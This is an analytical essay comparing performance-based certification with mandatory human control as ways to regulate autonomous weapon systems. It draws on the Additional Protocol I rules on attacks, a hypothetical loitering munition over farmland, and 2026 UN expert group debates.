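# Performance standards for autonomous weapons as an alternative to mandatory human control

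## Weapons that select their own targets, and two ways to regulate them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades and have aimed them mostly at missiles, ships and radars. Some now want to use them against more kinds of targets and in more kinds of places, including areas with civilians, and governments disagree about what rule should apply to these new uses.

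One proposal, a performance standard, would permit autonomous engagement only where a system has shown a required level of performance in a defined context. Its supporters usually base that level on human performance, so a weapon could attack without anyone's approval if it distinguished lawful targets from protected people and objects at least as well as human operators do. The competing proposal, a human control mandate, would require human judgement or control over the use of force, however well a machine performs.

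### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the one the US Department of Defense uses. Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the same idea among states, campaigners and scholars on both sides of the argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, also shares it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a human activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore knows what kind of thing it is meant to strike, but probably not which one, or exactly where and when.

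This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence. A landmine fits it, which is one reason Lundgren and Wood think it is too broad for most purposes. Narrow definitions also cause problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had none. It has since softened the wording. On 4 September 2026, a UN expert group adopted a report with its own characterisation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", discusses the adoption. The group's wording covers weapons that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the loss-of-life condition excludes much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

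Most navies carry close-in weapon systems, guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles. The American Aegis system for ships and the Patriot system on land have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle, while a person watches and can override them, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Anti-radiation missiles home in on enemy radar signals. Loitering munitions are flying bombs that circle over an area and search it, and some can attack without a human choosing the target.

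The older weapons were used where they were unlikely to hit civilians or friendly forces. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, sat in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. There were no civilian targets at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. According to the ICRC, militaries still use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. That record is weak evidence of how a weapon would perform over a road busy with civilian traffic.

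Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on some borderline cases. Nobody considers a missile autonomous if it homes in on a ship that an operator has already picked. But the CBU-105, a bomb that the United States used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each finds its own vehicle to attack. The US Department of Defense calls this semi-autonomous because, as CNAS explains, a human chose the group. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions of this type as autonomous weapons, so whether a rule on autonomous weapons covers the CBU-105 depends on which definition it uses.

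Software that only recommends targets, which militaries call a decision support system, falls outside the definition. It may use the same image recognition as an autonomous weapon, but a person receives the recommendation and decides whether to attack. Any rule that relies on human control raises the question of how much that person really decides.

### The law that either rule has to serve

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. Article 48 states the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.

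Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those using weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Its principle of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. An attack can therefore be unlawful even if the weapon correctly identifies a tank, because the expected harm to civilians nearby may be excessive.

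Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, to choose means that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack when the facts change.

Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. It covers anyone who "should be recognized" to be in that condition, so an attacker's honest failure to notice is not automatically an excuse. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the legality of many autonomous weapons, notes that a soldier has to express surrender clearly and that a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. What an attacker should recognise also depends on the information reasonably available. Infantry clearing a trench, for example, can see and hear things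 that a helicopter crew cannot. Because the legal standard for humans varies in this way, "as good as a human" is already ambiguous.

These articles allow a commander to attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided the commander has taken the required precautions and the harm is not excessive. Existing law therefore doesn't require perfect accuracy from people or machines, so it would be unfair to fault a performance standard just for tolerating some errors.

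Lawyers disagree about how far the articles already settle the matter. The ICRC reads them as presupposing human judgement about each particular context. It argues that because nobody intervenes after activation, the commander has to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere and at any time the weapon is active. The commander can do this only if there are tight limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used more than the weapons themselves, and that a weapon does not breach it merely because mistakes are possible.

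The gap narrows for some targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts that tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by their nature, carry a much lower risk of error than objects that become targets through their use. Its example of the latter is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus looks the same whether or not it is a target, whereas a tank stays a military objective.

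### Prescribing a method or prescribing a result

Regulators in other fields are familiar with this choice. A building code can specify a fire door's material and thickness, or it can require that the door hold back a fire for an hour and let the builder decide how.

A regulator that prescribes the method has to know in advance which method works. Checking compliance is then fairly easy, since an inspector can measure the door. But everyone can comply without achieving the result, and a better door stays illegal until someone rewrites the code. If the regulator prescribes the result instead, it doesn't need to know how to build doors, but it has to say how much performance is enough and be able to measure it. This approach is attractive because the means of compliance can change as technology does, which is why the Mercatus Center, a policy institute, praises the US aviation regulator's performance-based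 rules.

It is much less clear how well result-based rules work in practice. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese writes that the case for them remains "largely theoretical and conjectural". He wants regulators to keep result-based rules as an option, but to examine them and their alternatives equally hard and ask how each would be enforced.

A result-based rule depends on the assumption that the outcomes it achieves will be close to those it mandates. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) centres its criticism on this assumption. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the emissions test because their software detected test conditions and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars appeared to emit up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal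 limits. The regulator had set a numerical limit, but its test procedure measured only how a car behaved during the test.

The assumption can also fail without cheating, when a company meets the measured target by sacrificing something that nobody measures. The Mercatus Center advises agencies to watch for such trade-offs and to consider large penalties where evasion is likely or costly. Penalties work only if an authority can detect and punish evasion, which is a lot to assume about armies at war.

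A performance standard for weapons is a result-based rule. The result that matters is what the weapon strikes in war, which becomes known only after certification, if at all. The certificate therefore has to rest on a test score, and the standard works only as well as that score predicts what the weapon will strike. The Volkswagen case is relevant here because the cars met emissions limits in the test but exceeded them on the road.

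A human control mandate has the usual weakness of rules that prescribe a method. It assumes that the method, here putting a human in the process, leads to lawful attacks. This may be true, but anyone who demands evidence that test scores predict battlefield conduct should demand evidence for this assumption too, unless they support human control for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as some supporters of the mandate do.

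Some rules prescribe neither the method nor the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe rules that require an organisation to plan how it will pursue a public goal but let it choose how to reach that goal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to conduct its own legal review of a new weapon before using it, which looks much like this kind of rule.

### A loitering munition among civilian traffic

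In a hypothetical case, an army expects enemy armoured vehicles to move through a farming district where cars, buses, lorries, tractors and excavators are using the same roads. An operator launches a loitering munition and assigns it a square of 10 km by 10 km. As the munition flies over the square, its software compares what the cameras and infrared sensors detect with a target profile for armoured vehicles. The engagement cut-off is the level of confidence at which the software treats an object as a target. When a match exceeds it, the munition dives and explodes without anyone confirming the target.

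The United States developed such a weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leadership refused to field it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer flight. A data link to an operator could have dealt with the problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack. Senior officials had to make a judgement about risk because there was no agreed level at which test results would be good enough. A performance standard would set that level beforehand.

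Under such a standard, the munition may fly if it has a certificate that covers the mission. It earns the certificate by reaching the threshold in tests that compare it with human operators in similar conditions. A certificate for dry farmland in daylight would not cover the same square after snowfall, or after enemy crews had started hiding their vehicles under farm tarpaulins. Where the certificate applies, no human looks at the picture before the strike, so the safety of the people on the bus depends on how good the test was.

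A human control mandate could treat the same munition in at least three ways. The strictest version requires an operator to see the image and approve each strike. The munition is then no longer an autonomous weapon, and it needs the data link that LOCAAS lacked.

A looser form puts the control before launch. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft from the UN expert group, would have had states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time. The munition might well pass. It has a perimeter and hunts only military vehicles, and the army could add a time limit. The difficult condition is that those responsible must be able to anticipate its effects adequately, and with civilian traffic on the roads reasonable officers could disagree about whether they can. (The group's final report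 kept human control but dropped the references to predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.)

The ICRC wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. That rule would bar the munition from this square however well it scored, even though a tank is about the least ambiguous target on land.

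Without any new rule, whether the weapon's use is lawful would depend on the particular attack. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* considers nearly the same situation, an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an area with heavy construction vehicles. It concludes that using the weapon could be lawful if destroying the armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

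"At least as good as a human" does not yet tell anyone whether this munition may fly. Whoever drafts the performance standard has to supply:

- a human baseline, the measured human performance with which the machine is compared. It could come from drone operators watching the same video, or from soldiers on the ground, rested or exhausted.
- a measure of error. Striking a tractor is a false positive and missing a tank is a false negative, and a single accuracy figure hides the difference.
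- a threshold, the level of performance that the munition must reach. It might be parity with the baseline or something much stricter.
- a certified context: the target types, terrain, weather, area, duration and enemy behaviour for which the certificate holds.
- a test that resembles that context closely enough for the score to mean something.
- a burden of proof, which settles who has to show what, and whether the munition may fly in the meantime.
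- a certifier, who might be the army that wants the weapon or somebody with less to gain.
- enforcement, for the day when the munition does worse than its certificate promised, or a commander sends it to a square that the certificate never covered.

Drafters of a human control mandate must do the same work. If an operator must approve each strike, someone still has to decide how long the operator must look at the target image, how often operators may mistake a tractor for a tank before their approval stops counting as control, and who will check that these requirements are met.

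## The performance standard and the reasons for it

People who think good performance could justify autonomous attacks disagree about how good it must be. Some want the weapon to do better than human operators, while others would accept one that does as well. Several lawyers set no performance level and instead ask whether each attack would be lawful in the circumstances. Only some of these proposals would require test results before an army could use the weapon.

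### Certification in place of control

Mary Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes replacing "meaningful human control", which campaigners demand, with "meaningful human certification". She thinks the campaigners' phrase is too vague to be useful. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off, which requires good judgement under severe time pressure.

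Her certification has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. That decision must respect distinction and proportionality, and it is clear who is accountable for it. At the design layer, the weapon must be able to identify and engage the certified target with a higher chance of success than a human. For the loitering munition over farmland, an officer would certify enemy armour in that square as a target, and the munition would need to have been shown to tell armour from tractors better than people do.

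Cummings considers the Tomahawk cruise missile much better than a pilot at hitting buildings, bridges and roads, whose locations are fixed and mapped. She counts it as a weapon that already meets her criterion. But a person chooses the Tomahawk's target before launch, so it isn't an autonomous weapon system. Her one example of success therefore provides little evidence about weapons that search for targets themselves.

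For targets that move or appear unexpectedly, she wants proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". Besides identifying targets better, the weapon must respond better to unexpected events and respect the rules of engagement, the orders governing when force is allowed. She doesn't define "significantly", and elsewhere in the article she asks only for "better". The word could mean a large improvement or merely a statistically reliable one. With enough trials, a tester could establish that a machine makes 19 errors per thousand civilian vehicles where people make 20, even though so small an improvement would make hardly anyone on the road safer.

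In 2019 Cummings thought that no system relying on machine learning met her standard or would meet it soon. Computer vision struggled with ordinary vehicles in unusual poses, such as a bus on its side, and such poses are common on battlefields. That evidence about computer vision is now old. She meant her standard to allow for progress, and she argues that if a system ever proved superior to humans against moving targets, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

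In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, adopts Cummings's two layers but describes the second as ensuring that the weapon can complete its mission "at least as well as human soldiers". This lowers the requirement from outperforming humans to matching them, and he doesn't comment on the change. If human operators wrongly pick out 20 of every thousand civilian vehicles as targets, a munition with the same error rate meets Heller's wording but not Cummings's.

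Heller prefers certification to control mainly because the people who program and activate an autonomous weapon make their decisions in advance, when they are less stressed and have time to consult others and reason things through. Soldiers in combat, and operators supervising a weapon in real time, have to decide quickly and mostly by intuition. He concedes that the people who program and activate the weapon have biases too, but expects those biases to distort their decisions less.

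He gives little weight to the trade-off that people who decide earlier may be calmer but know less about who will be on the road when the munition arrives. Time to think doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Cummings's own example of a mistake at the strategic layer is NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted partly from faulty maps and a review that missed the error.

Supporters of certification often rely on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines could comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. Heller cites two of Arkin's reasons from *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009): designers can leave out the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement, and they can store the laws of war in a part of the machine's memory that nobody can alter without two-key permission.

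Heller suggests that a machine with such constraints could not carry out an order to attack people it had classified as civilians. It would still attack civilians it had misclassified as combatants. The constraint would therefore help against deliberate crimes but not against misidentification, which the certification test is mostly about. Arkin's claim is a reason to hope that some machine will pass, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to find out which one.

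### Existing law, applied case by case

Schmitt and Thurnher, then lawyers at the US Naval War College, oppose a ban in *Out of the Loop* (2013) and think existing law can regulate autonomous weapons. They distinguish between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and an unlawful use of a lawful weapon. Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the 1991 Gulf War. The missile was too inaccurate to hit military targets there reliably, so those attacks were unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have used it against troops in open desert.

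They apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants at all could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, but not targets along a road with military and civilian traffic. A weapon intended to attack people in cities must be able to tell civilians from combatants, or it is unlawful from the start. So the performance that the law requires varies with the place, and in some places it is close to zero.

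Schmitt and Thurnher also insist that autonomous weapons may not be held to a higher legal standard than human-operated ones. Both have to meet a standard of reasonableness. When a machine's identification of a target is uncertain, they would have it hold fire wherever a reasonable attacker with the same information would. The reasonable attacker is a legal standard, not a measured average, and actual operators, tired and watching a poor video feed, might fall well short of it. A machine that only matched such operators could then pass a test of parity with humans and still attack where a reasonable person would have held back.

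The duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm, which Schmitt and Thurnher regard as the key to the controversy, also requires a comparison between weapons. Suppose the munition has matched human operators in every test, but the army also has a crewed drone that would do less harm in this square. If using the drone would not reduce the chance of success or seriously endanger its crew, the law forbids using the munition for that attack, however well it tested. In this respect, existing law can be stricter than a certificate. It is also easier to interpret loosely, because it depends on which systems are feasible to use, and the attacker judges that. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge a "fair degree of elasticity".

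Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) reach a similar position in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which expands a 2013 essay by Anderson and Waxman. They want legal standards to be neutral between humans and machines, so that both are judged by how well they comply with the law. They therefore reject meaningful human control as a first principle.

They come somewhat closer to a performance standard than Schmitt and Thurnher do. They want lawyers and engineers to translate legal requirements into properties that can be tested and measured. They also raise the possibility that an eventual international instrument could include a "minimum sensory requirement standard" for weapons that have to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. If that means a minimum quality of sensors, it prescribes a method, like a rule about the thickness of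 a fire door. A munition could have excellent infrared sensors and still mistake excavators for tanks.

Of these proposals, only Cummings's certification, in her version or Heller's, makes permission to use a weapon depend on a test comparing its performance with that of humans. Under the case-by-case approach, test results would inform the state's weapons review and the commander's judgement, but a commander could lawfully use a weapon that performed worse than humans if no civilians were present.

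### The argument from fewer deaths

Despite these differences, the writers mostly rely on one argument:

1. Rules on weapons should aim to reduce wrongful deaths.
2. People who decide on attacks make mistakes that kill protected people.
3. A machine could make fewer such mistakes, at least in some contexts.
4. A rule that forbids the machine in those contexts therefore costs lives.

The first step in the argument is moral and the next two are empirical. The conclusion also depends on a further empirical assumption about what armies would do without the machine.

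Anderson and colleagues state the moral premise most directly. They take the legal principle of humanity to require whichever methods best protect people, whether or not a human operates the weapon. Someone who believes killing by machine violates human dignity, or leaves nobody accountable, can accept all the empirical claims and still reject the conclusion.

The moral premise, if accepted, not only permits the use of machines that perform well but also supports Cummings's obligation to use them. It also implies that a human crew should stay on the ground when a better machine is available. A standard that only machines have to pass does not require either.

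Human error is well documented. Heller's main argument is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls his emotions and acts as he intends, and that no such soldier exists. He cites a 1993 experiment by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, in which naval officers trained in air defence assessed approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers neglected how common real threats were, didn't consider how reliable their sources were, and gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusion. Experienced officers had the same biases as trainees, which makes it hard to argue that better training would solve the problem.

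Heller also reports two estimates of the harm from misidentification. Larry Lewis attributed half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan to it, and Gregory McNeal attributed 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to it. If even the lower figure is right, better identification could save many people. But a performance standard requires the rate at which operators mistake civilians for targets. That rate can't be calculated from these shares of the harm, because they leave out the cases in which operators identified people correctly.

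Machines could also plausibly make fewer errors. Anderson and colleagues point out that a weapon with nobody aboard puts less pressure on soldiers to use heavy force in self-defence. A shorter delay between identifying a target and striking it also leaves less time for civilians to come near. They cite the 2011 war in Libya, when NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to strike fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city, so NATO asked the United States for drones. But people flew those drones remotely, so the episode is better evidence for aircraft that can stay overhead longer than for weapons that choose their own targets.

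Heller goes further and predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have. He is right to use real soldiers as the benchmark rather than ideal ones, but he compares them with a machine that nobody had yet built.

A performance standard doesn't depend on his forecast, because no machine would fly unless it passed. Even someone who doubts that machines will improve enough could therefore support a strict standard. But that person would have to trust the test, and Cummings, whose own proposal relied on such testing, wrote in 2019 that engineers did not yet know how to test these systems for possible errors.

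The conclusion that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths also depends on what an attacker would do without the autonomous weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that under a ban, an attacker could lawfully use a human-controlled weapon that does more harm, provided that the harm was not excessive. This is correct if the attack goes ahead anyway. Without the autonomous munition, the army in the farming district might shell the road, send a crewed drone or hold off attacking the armour that day. The ban would probably increase civilian deaths if the army shelled the road and reduce them if it waited.

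The number of attacks matters as much as the error rate. Suppose people wrongly strike civilians in two of every hundred attacks and a machine does so in one. If the machine is so cheap and convenient that the army makes 300 attacks instead of 100, three attacks will hit civilians instead of two. Heller discusses a larger version of this problem: by sparing soldiers and civilians, autonomous weapons may make it easier for democratic governments to go to war. He calls this the most persuasive objection to the weapons, but replies that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think total deaths would fall.

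The argument also usually rests on a comparison between a machine and a human, but the real alternative may be both together. Under a human control mandate, software could propose a target and an operator could confirm it, and the pair might make fewer mistakes than either alone. Heller doubts this because operators tend to trust automated systems too much, and this tendency grows as the systems become more reliable. If he is right, the operator's approval adds little. Whether the pair does better is also an empirical question, and a comparison would have to include the pair to answer it.

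### What governments have claimed

The United States cited humanitarian benefits in working papers from 2018, and Russia has done so more recently. In preparatory talks held in the week after the UN expert group adopted its report in September 2026, Russia's delegation said it saw big advantages in lethal autonomous weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. The delegation also said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

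Russia was therefore using the prospect of better performance to argue against new rules, which would include a binding performance standard. In its statement, Russia did not say how large the advantages were or how to measure them. The US delegation at the same talks wanted more work on how existing law applies and on what measures states should take to comply with it. It didn't suggest a numerical threshold either.

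In the United Nations transcript, Brazil regretted that the expert group had dropped references to reliability and predictability, and France listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the subjects that still needed discussion. Governments that wanted a numerical threshold would have to settle those characteristics first, because the threshold would mean little until states agreed on how to measure performance.

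## The human control mandate and the reasons for it

Governments and campaigners who want human control agree that people should direct the use of force, but they disagree about when a person has to act. Whether a human control mandate would bar the loitering munition from the farming district depends on when it requires a person to act.

### What a mandate can require

The strictest version of the mandate requires a person to approve each strike. The munition finds a vehicle, sends back an image and waits for approval. If the operator is busy or the enemy jams the link, it doesn't attack. This version therefore amounts to a ban on autonomous engagement.

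A looser version of the mandate requires only that a human supervise the weapon and be able to veto a strike. The weapon goes ahead unless someone stops it, so it will strike if the operator is distracted. Engineers can program the munition to hold fire when it loses the link, but then an enemy can keep it from firing by jamming the link. The value of a veto also depends on the operator's workload. Someone watching one munition with thirty seconds' notice may well catch a mistake, but probably won't when watching forty with three seconds' notice, although both arrangements count as supervision.

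The loosest version puts human control before launch, through limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, so nobody has to view images during the attack. An area limit keeps the munition away from the village, and a time limit ends the search before the evening traffic starts. A cap on engagements limits the damage if the recognition software is faulty. Suppose the army launches forty munitions and the software mistakes a common make of tractor for a tank. Without a cap, the army could destroy forty tractors before anyone looks at the results. If a person has to reauthorise the mission after every five strikes, the army could destroy five tractors before someone has a chance to notice the fault. Norway defended the cap on roughly these grounds in the UN expert group's last session, according to an unofficial automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group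 of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

The group's chair put the choice between these versions to governments in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked whether people could exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. Most later argument was about this question.

Article 36 (2016), a British advocacy group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, identified early on a weakness in limits set beforehand. It reads existing law as requiring human judgement and control over each individual attack. But if an army may call a whole day's search of a large area one "attack", a single decision in the morning satisfies the requirement, and very little human judgement goes into any particular strike. Whether one decision can cover the munition's whole square depends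 on what "attack" means, and the Geneva Conventions were not written with loitering munitions in mind.

Supporters of control also have not said how large an area is too large. In the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's delegate defended the proposed limits partly on the grounds that they set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. She also noted that the text required only that users be able to restrict or deactivate the weapon. This made the limits easier for governments to accept, but an officer cannot use them to determine whether six hours over the farming district is too long.

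### Control over the weapon or over its effects

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, prohibit those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its 2026 working paper proposed a clause prohibiting weapons that target people, which would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents persons in some other way. The ICRC also wanted a clause limiting the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

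The ICRC's delegate told the expert group that current law "requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack", but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon system. The ICRC derives this from existing duties to anticipate, direct and limit what a weapon does. Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points that morning.

This is a significant concession to supporters of performance standards, because nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing how well it works. To control those effects, an officer who limits the munition to one square for one hour still needs test results showing how often it confuses tractors with armour.

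The concession doesn't settle how precise the anticipation has to be. Tests might show that the munition wrongly attacks about one in every thousand tractors it detects. The officer would then know roughly how many mistakes to expect, but not where. Singapore argued in the same debate that the law requires a forward-looking assessment based on a weapon's normal or expected use, not perfect prediction. An error rate might satisfy that reading, but it is less likely to satisfy the ICRC, which wants the judgement tied to the circumstances of the specific attack.

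Singapore objected mainly to Ireland's proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the system's operation. It took this to mean constant human control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears six kilometres away, a person has twenty seconds to understand the situation and intervene, and less time for each missile in a salvo.

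The objection is sound against a rule that requires human approval or a usable veto in every case. It is weak against limits set before launch, because a crew can decide in advance that its guns may fire only at fast objects approaching the ship. It also doesn't justify exempting loitering munitions, which may circle for an hour before finding a target.

Norway replied that Singapore had misread the proposal. When the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that point, but they need not control it constantly. Norway also thought that a decision before activation would not always be enough. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, so commanders have to reassess an attack when circumstances change. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, but the shell lands within a minute or two. If a munition searches for an hour, a refugee convoy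 has time to turn onto the road, and the commander's reassessment has no effect if nobody can call off the munition. A short enough time limit would give civilians much of the protection that a veto would.

Israel objected to any suggestion of ongoing control. Its delegate argued that people could exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without continuous supervision. He denied that human control was itself a rule of the law of war, and he wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than the decision-making process. This is the argument for prescribing results over methods, but Israel proposed no way to measure the result. A rule that permits any weapon whose use "will comply" with the law, and lets the user decide whether it will, is much weaker than a performance standard.

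Pakistan pointed out that, under such wording, a state could meet its duty by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. An officer could be careful and still have no means of stopping the munition.

### Objections that no test score would answer

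Much of the campaign against autonomous weapons has relied on the claim that machines can't tell civilians from combatants. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who support a ban, warned in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that relying on this claim is risky because the objection no longer holds if machines improve. It could even become an argument for using the weapons, as it does for Cummings. Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to put human dignity first.

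Someone who opposed autonomous weapons only because of their errors should be glad to drop the objection if the weapons really do kill fewer civilians. That seems logically right to me, and it leaves Rosert and Sauer with a point about strategy, which can't show that the weapons are wrong. Their advice is useful mainly because opponents who follow it have to say which of their reasons would still hold if the weapons tested well.

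According to the dignity argument, a weapon that attacks someone when sensor readings match a profile wrongs that person, because nobody who understands what killing means has decided that they should die. The weapon treats the victim as a data point even if it identifies every combatant correctly, so the argument applies to soldiers as well as civilians.

The best reply to the dignity objection is that soldiers already kill people without considering them as individuals, as when an artillery crew shells a trench, and existing law allows this. It is also unclear how much dignity an operator adds if he looks at a grey shape for four seconds before pressing a button. A civilian might reasonably care more about the chance of being killed by mistake than about whether a person or a machine makes the mistake.

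Defenders of the argument can answer that the artillery officer decided to attack those soldiers in that trench, whereas the person who launches an anti-personnel munition lets software pick out the individuals. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks as the area the munition searches gets smaller. People who accept unobserved artillery fire will probably not find the argument decisive, though it may be decisive for those who already think some ways of killing are wrong regardless of the numbers.

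Responsibility raises a more practical problem. Panama told the expert group that human control was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation or a war crime. Suppose the munition destroys a bus. If the commander stayed within the certificate, the certifier relied on proper tests and the programmers did careful work, there may be nobody to punish.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, regards an autonomous weapon as a tool, so a person who uses one to commit a war crime has committed that crime. This reasoning covers a commander who deliberately sends the weapon into a square full of civilians, but not one who makes an honest mistake. Yet criminal law often leaves honest human mistakes unpunished too, and the state remains responsible for what its forces do. A certificate could also help investigators by recording who approved the weapon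 and for what conditions.

Human control can also lead to blaming the wrong person. If software recommends a strike and an operator has five seconds to approve it, the operator is easy to blame for a fault the designers introduced. A rule on responsibility has to ensure that people have enough time and information to deserve the blame, or assign it to whoever had both.

PACE also says that weighing likely civilian casualties against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one, and that humans must endorse it. A better chain of liability wouldn't meet that requirement. A supporter of certification can reply that the commander endorses the judgement before launch. Whether that is enough depends on how much the commander knows about who will be on the road, so PACE's argument supports narrow limits on time and area more clearly than it supports approval of each strike.

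The ICRC is also concerned that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces. Police might acquire anti-personnel systems, although human rights law permits them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Battlefield performance tests don't address these risks. Critics can fairly answer that remotely piloted drones raise the same concerns, and that export controls are the usual remedy. That answer is weaker for weapons that need no skilled operator, because a small group can more easily use them on a large scale.

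### Attacks on people and attacks on objects

These reasons don't all support the same ban. The dignity argument gives those who accept it a strong reason to forbid weapons that target people, but it gives no reason to forbid a ship's guns from shooting down a missile, since nobody is aboard the missile.

Tanks are a harder case because they have crews. The ICRC's proposed ban wouldn't cover the loitering munition, because its target profile represents a vehicle. But if the munition hits a tank and kills the crew, nobody has decided on their deaths in particular. A supporter of the distinction between targeting people and targeting objects can reply that the software classifies a machine, not a person. The distinction might mean little to the crew, but it is workable in a treaty.

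The concern about responsibility applies more widely. A munition that destroys a civilian bus raises the same problem whether it was designed to target soldiers or armour. But the problem largely disappears where protected people or objects are unlikely to be present, as with a mine in deep water. Even where they are present, the concern doesn't require a ban if states can assign responsibility in some other way.

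The ICRC opposes anti-personnel autonomous weapons partly because they could make errors. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering combatants. That judgement could change if machines became able to recognise surrender reliably, and Rosert and Sauer warned about this kind of dependence on technical limits. The concerns about dignity and police use would remain.

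Together, these reasons make a stronger case for banning autonomous attacks against people than for banning all autonomous engagement. To justify a general ban, its supporters would have to show that limits on targets, area and time can't keep the risk to protected people acceptable. That claim is empirical, so test results would be relevant to it.

### Requiring both control and performance

A state could adopt both rules, so that the munition must hold a certificate and a commander must limit its mission. The certificate would exclude software known to be bad at recognising tractors. The limits would reduce the damage if the software did well in the test but badly over the farming district.

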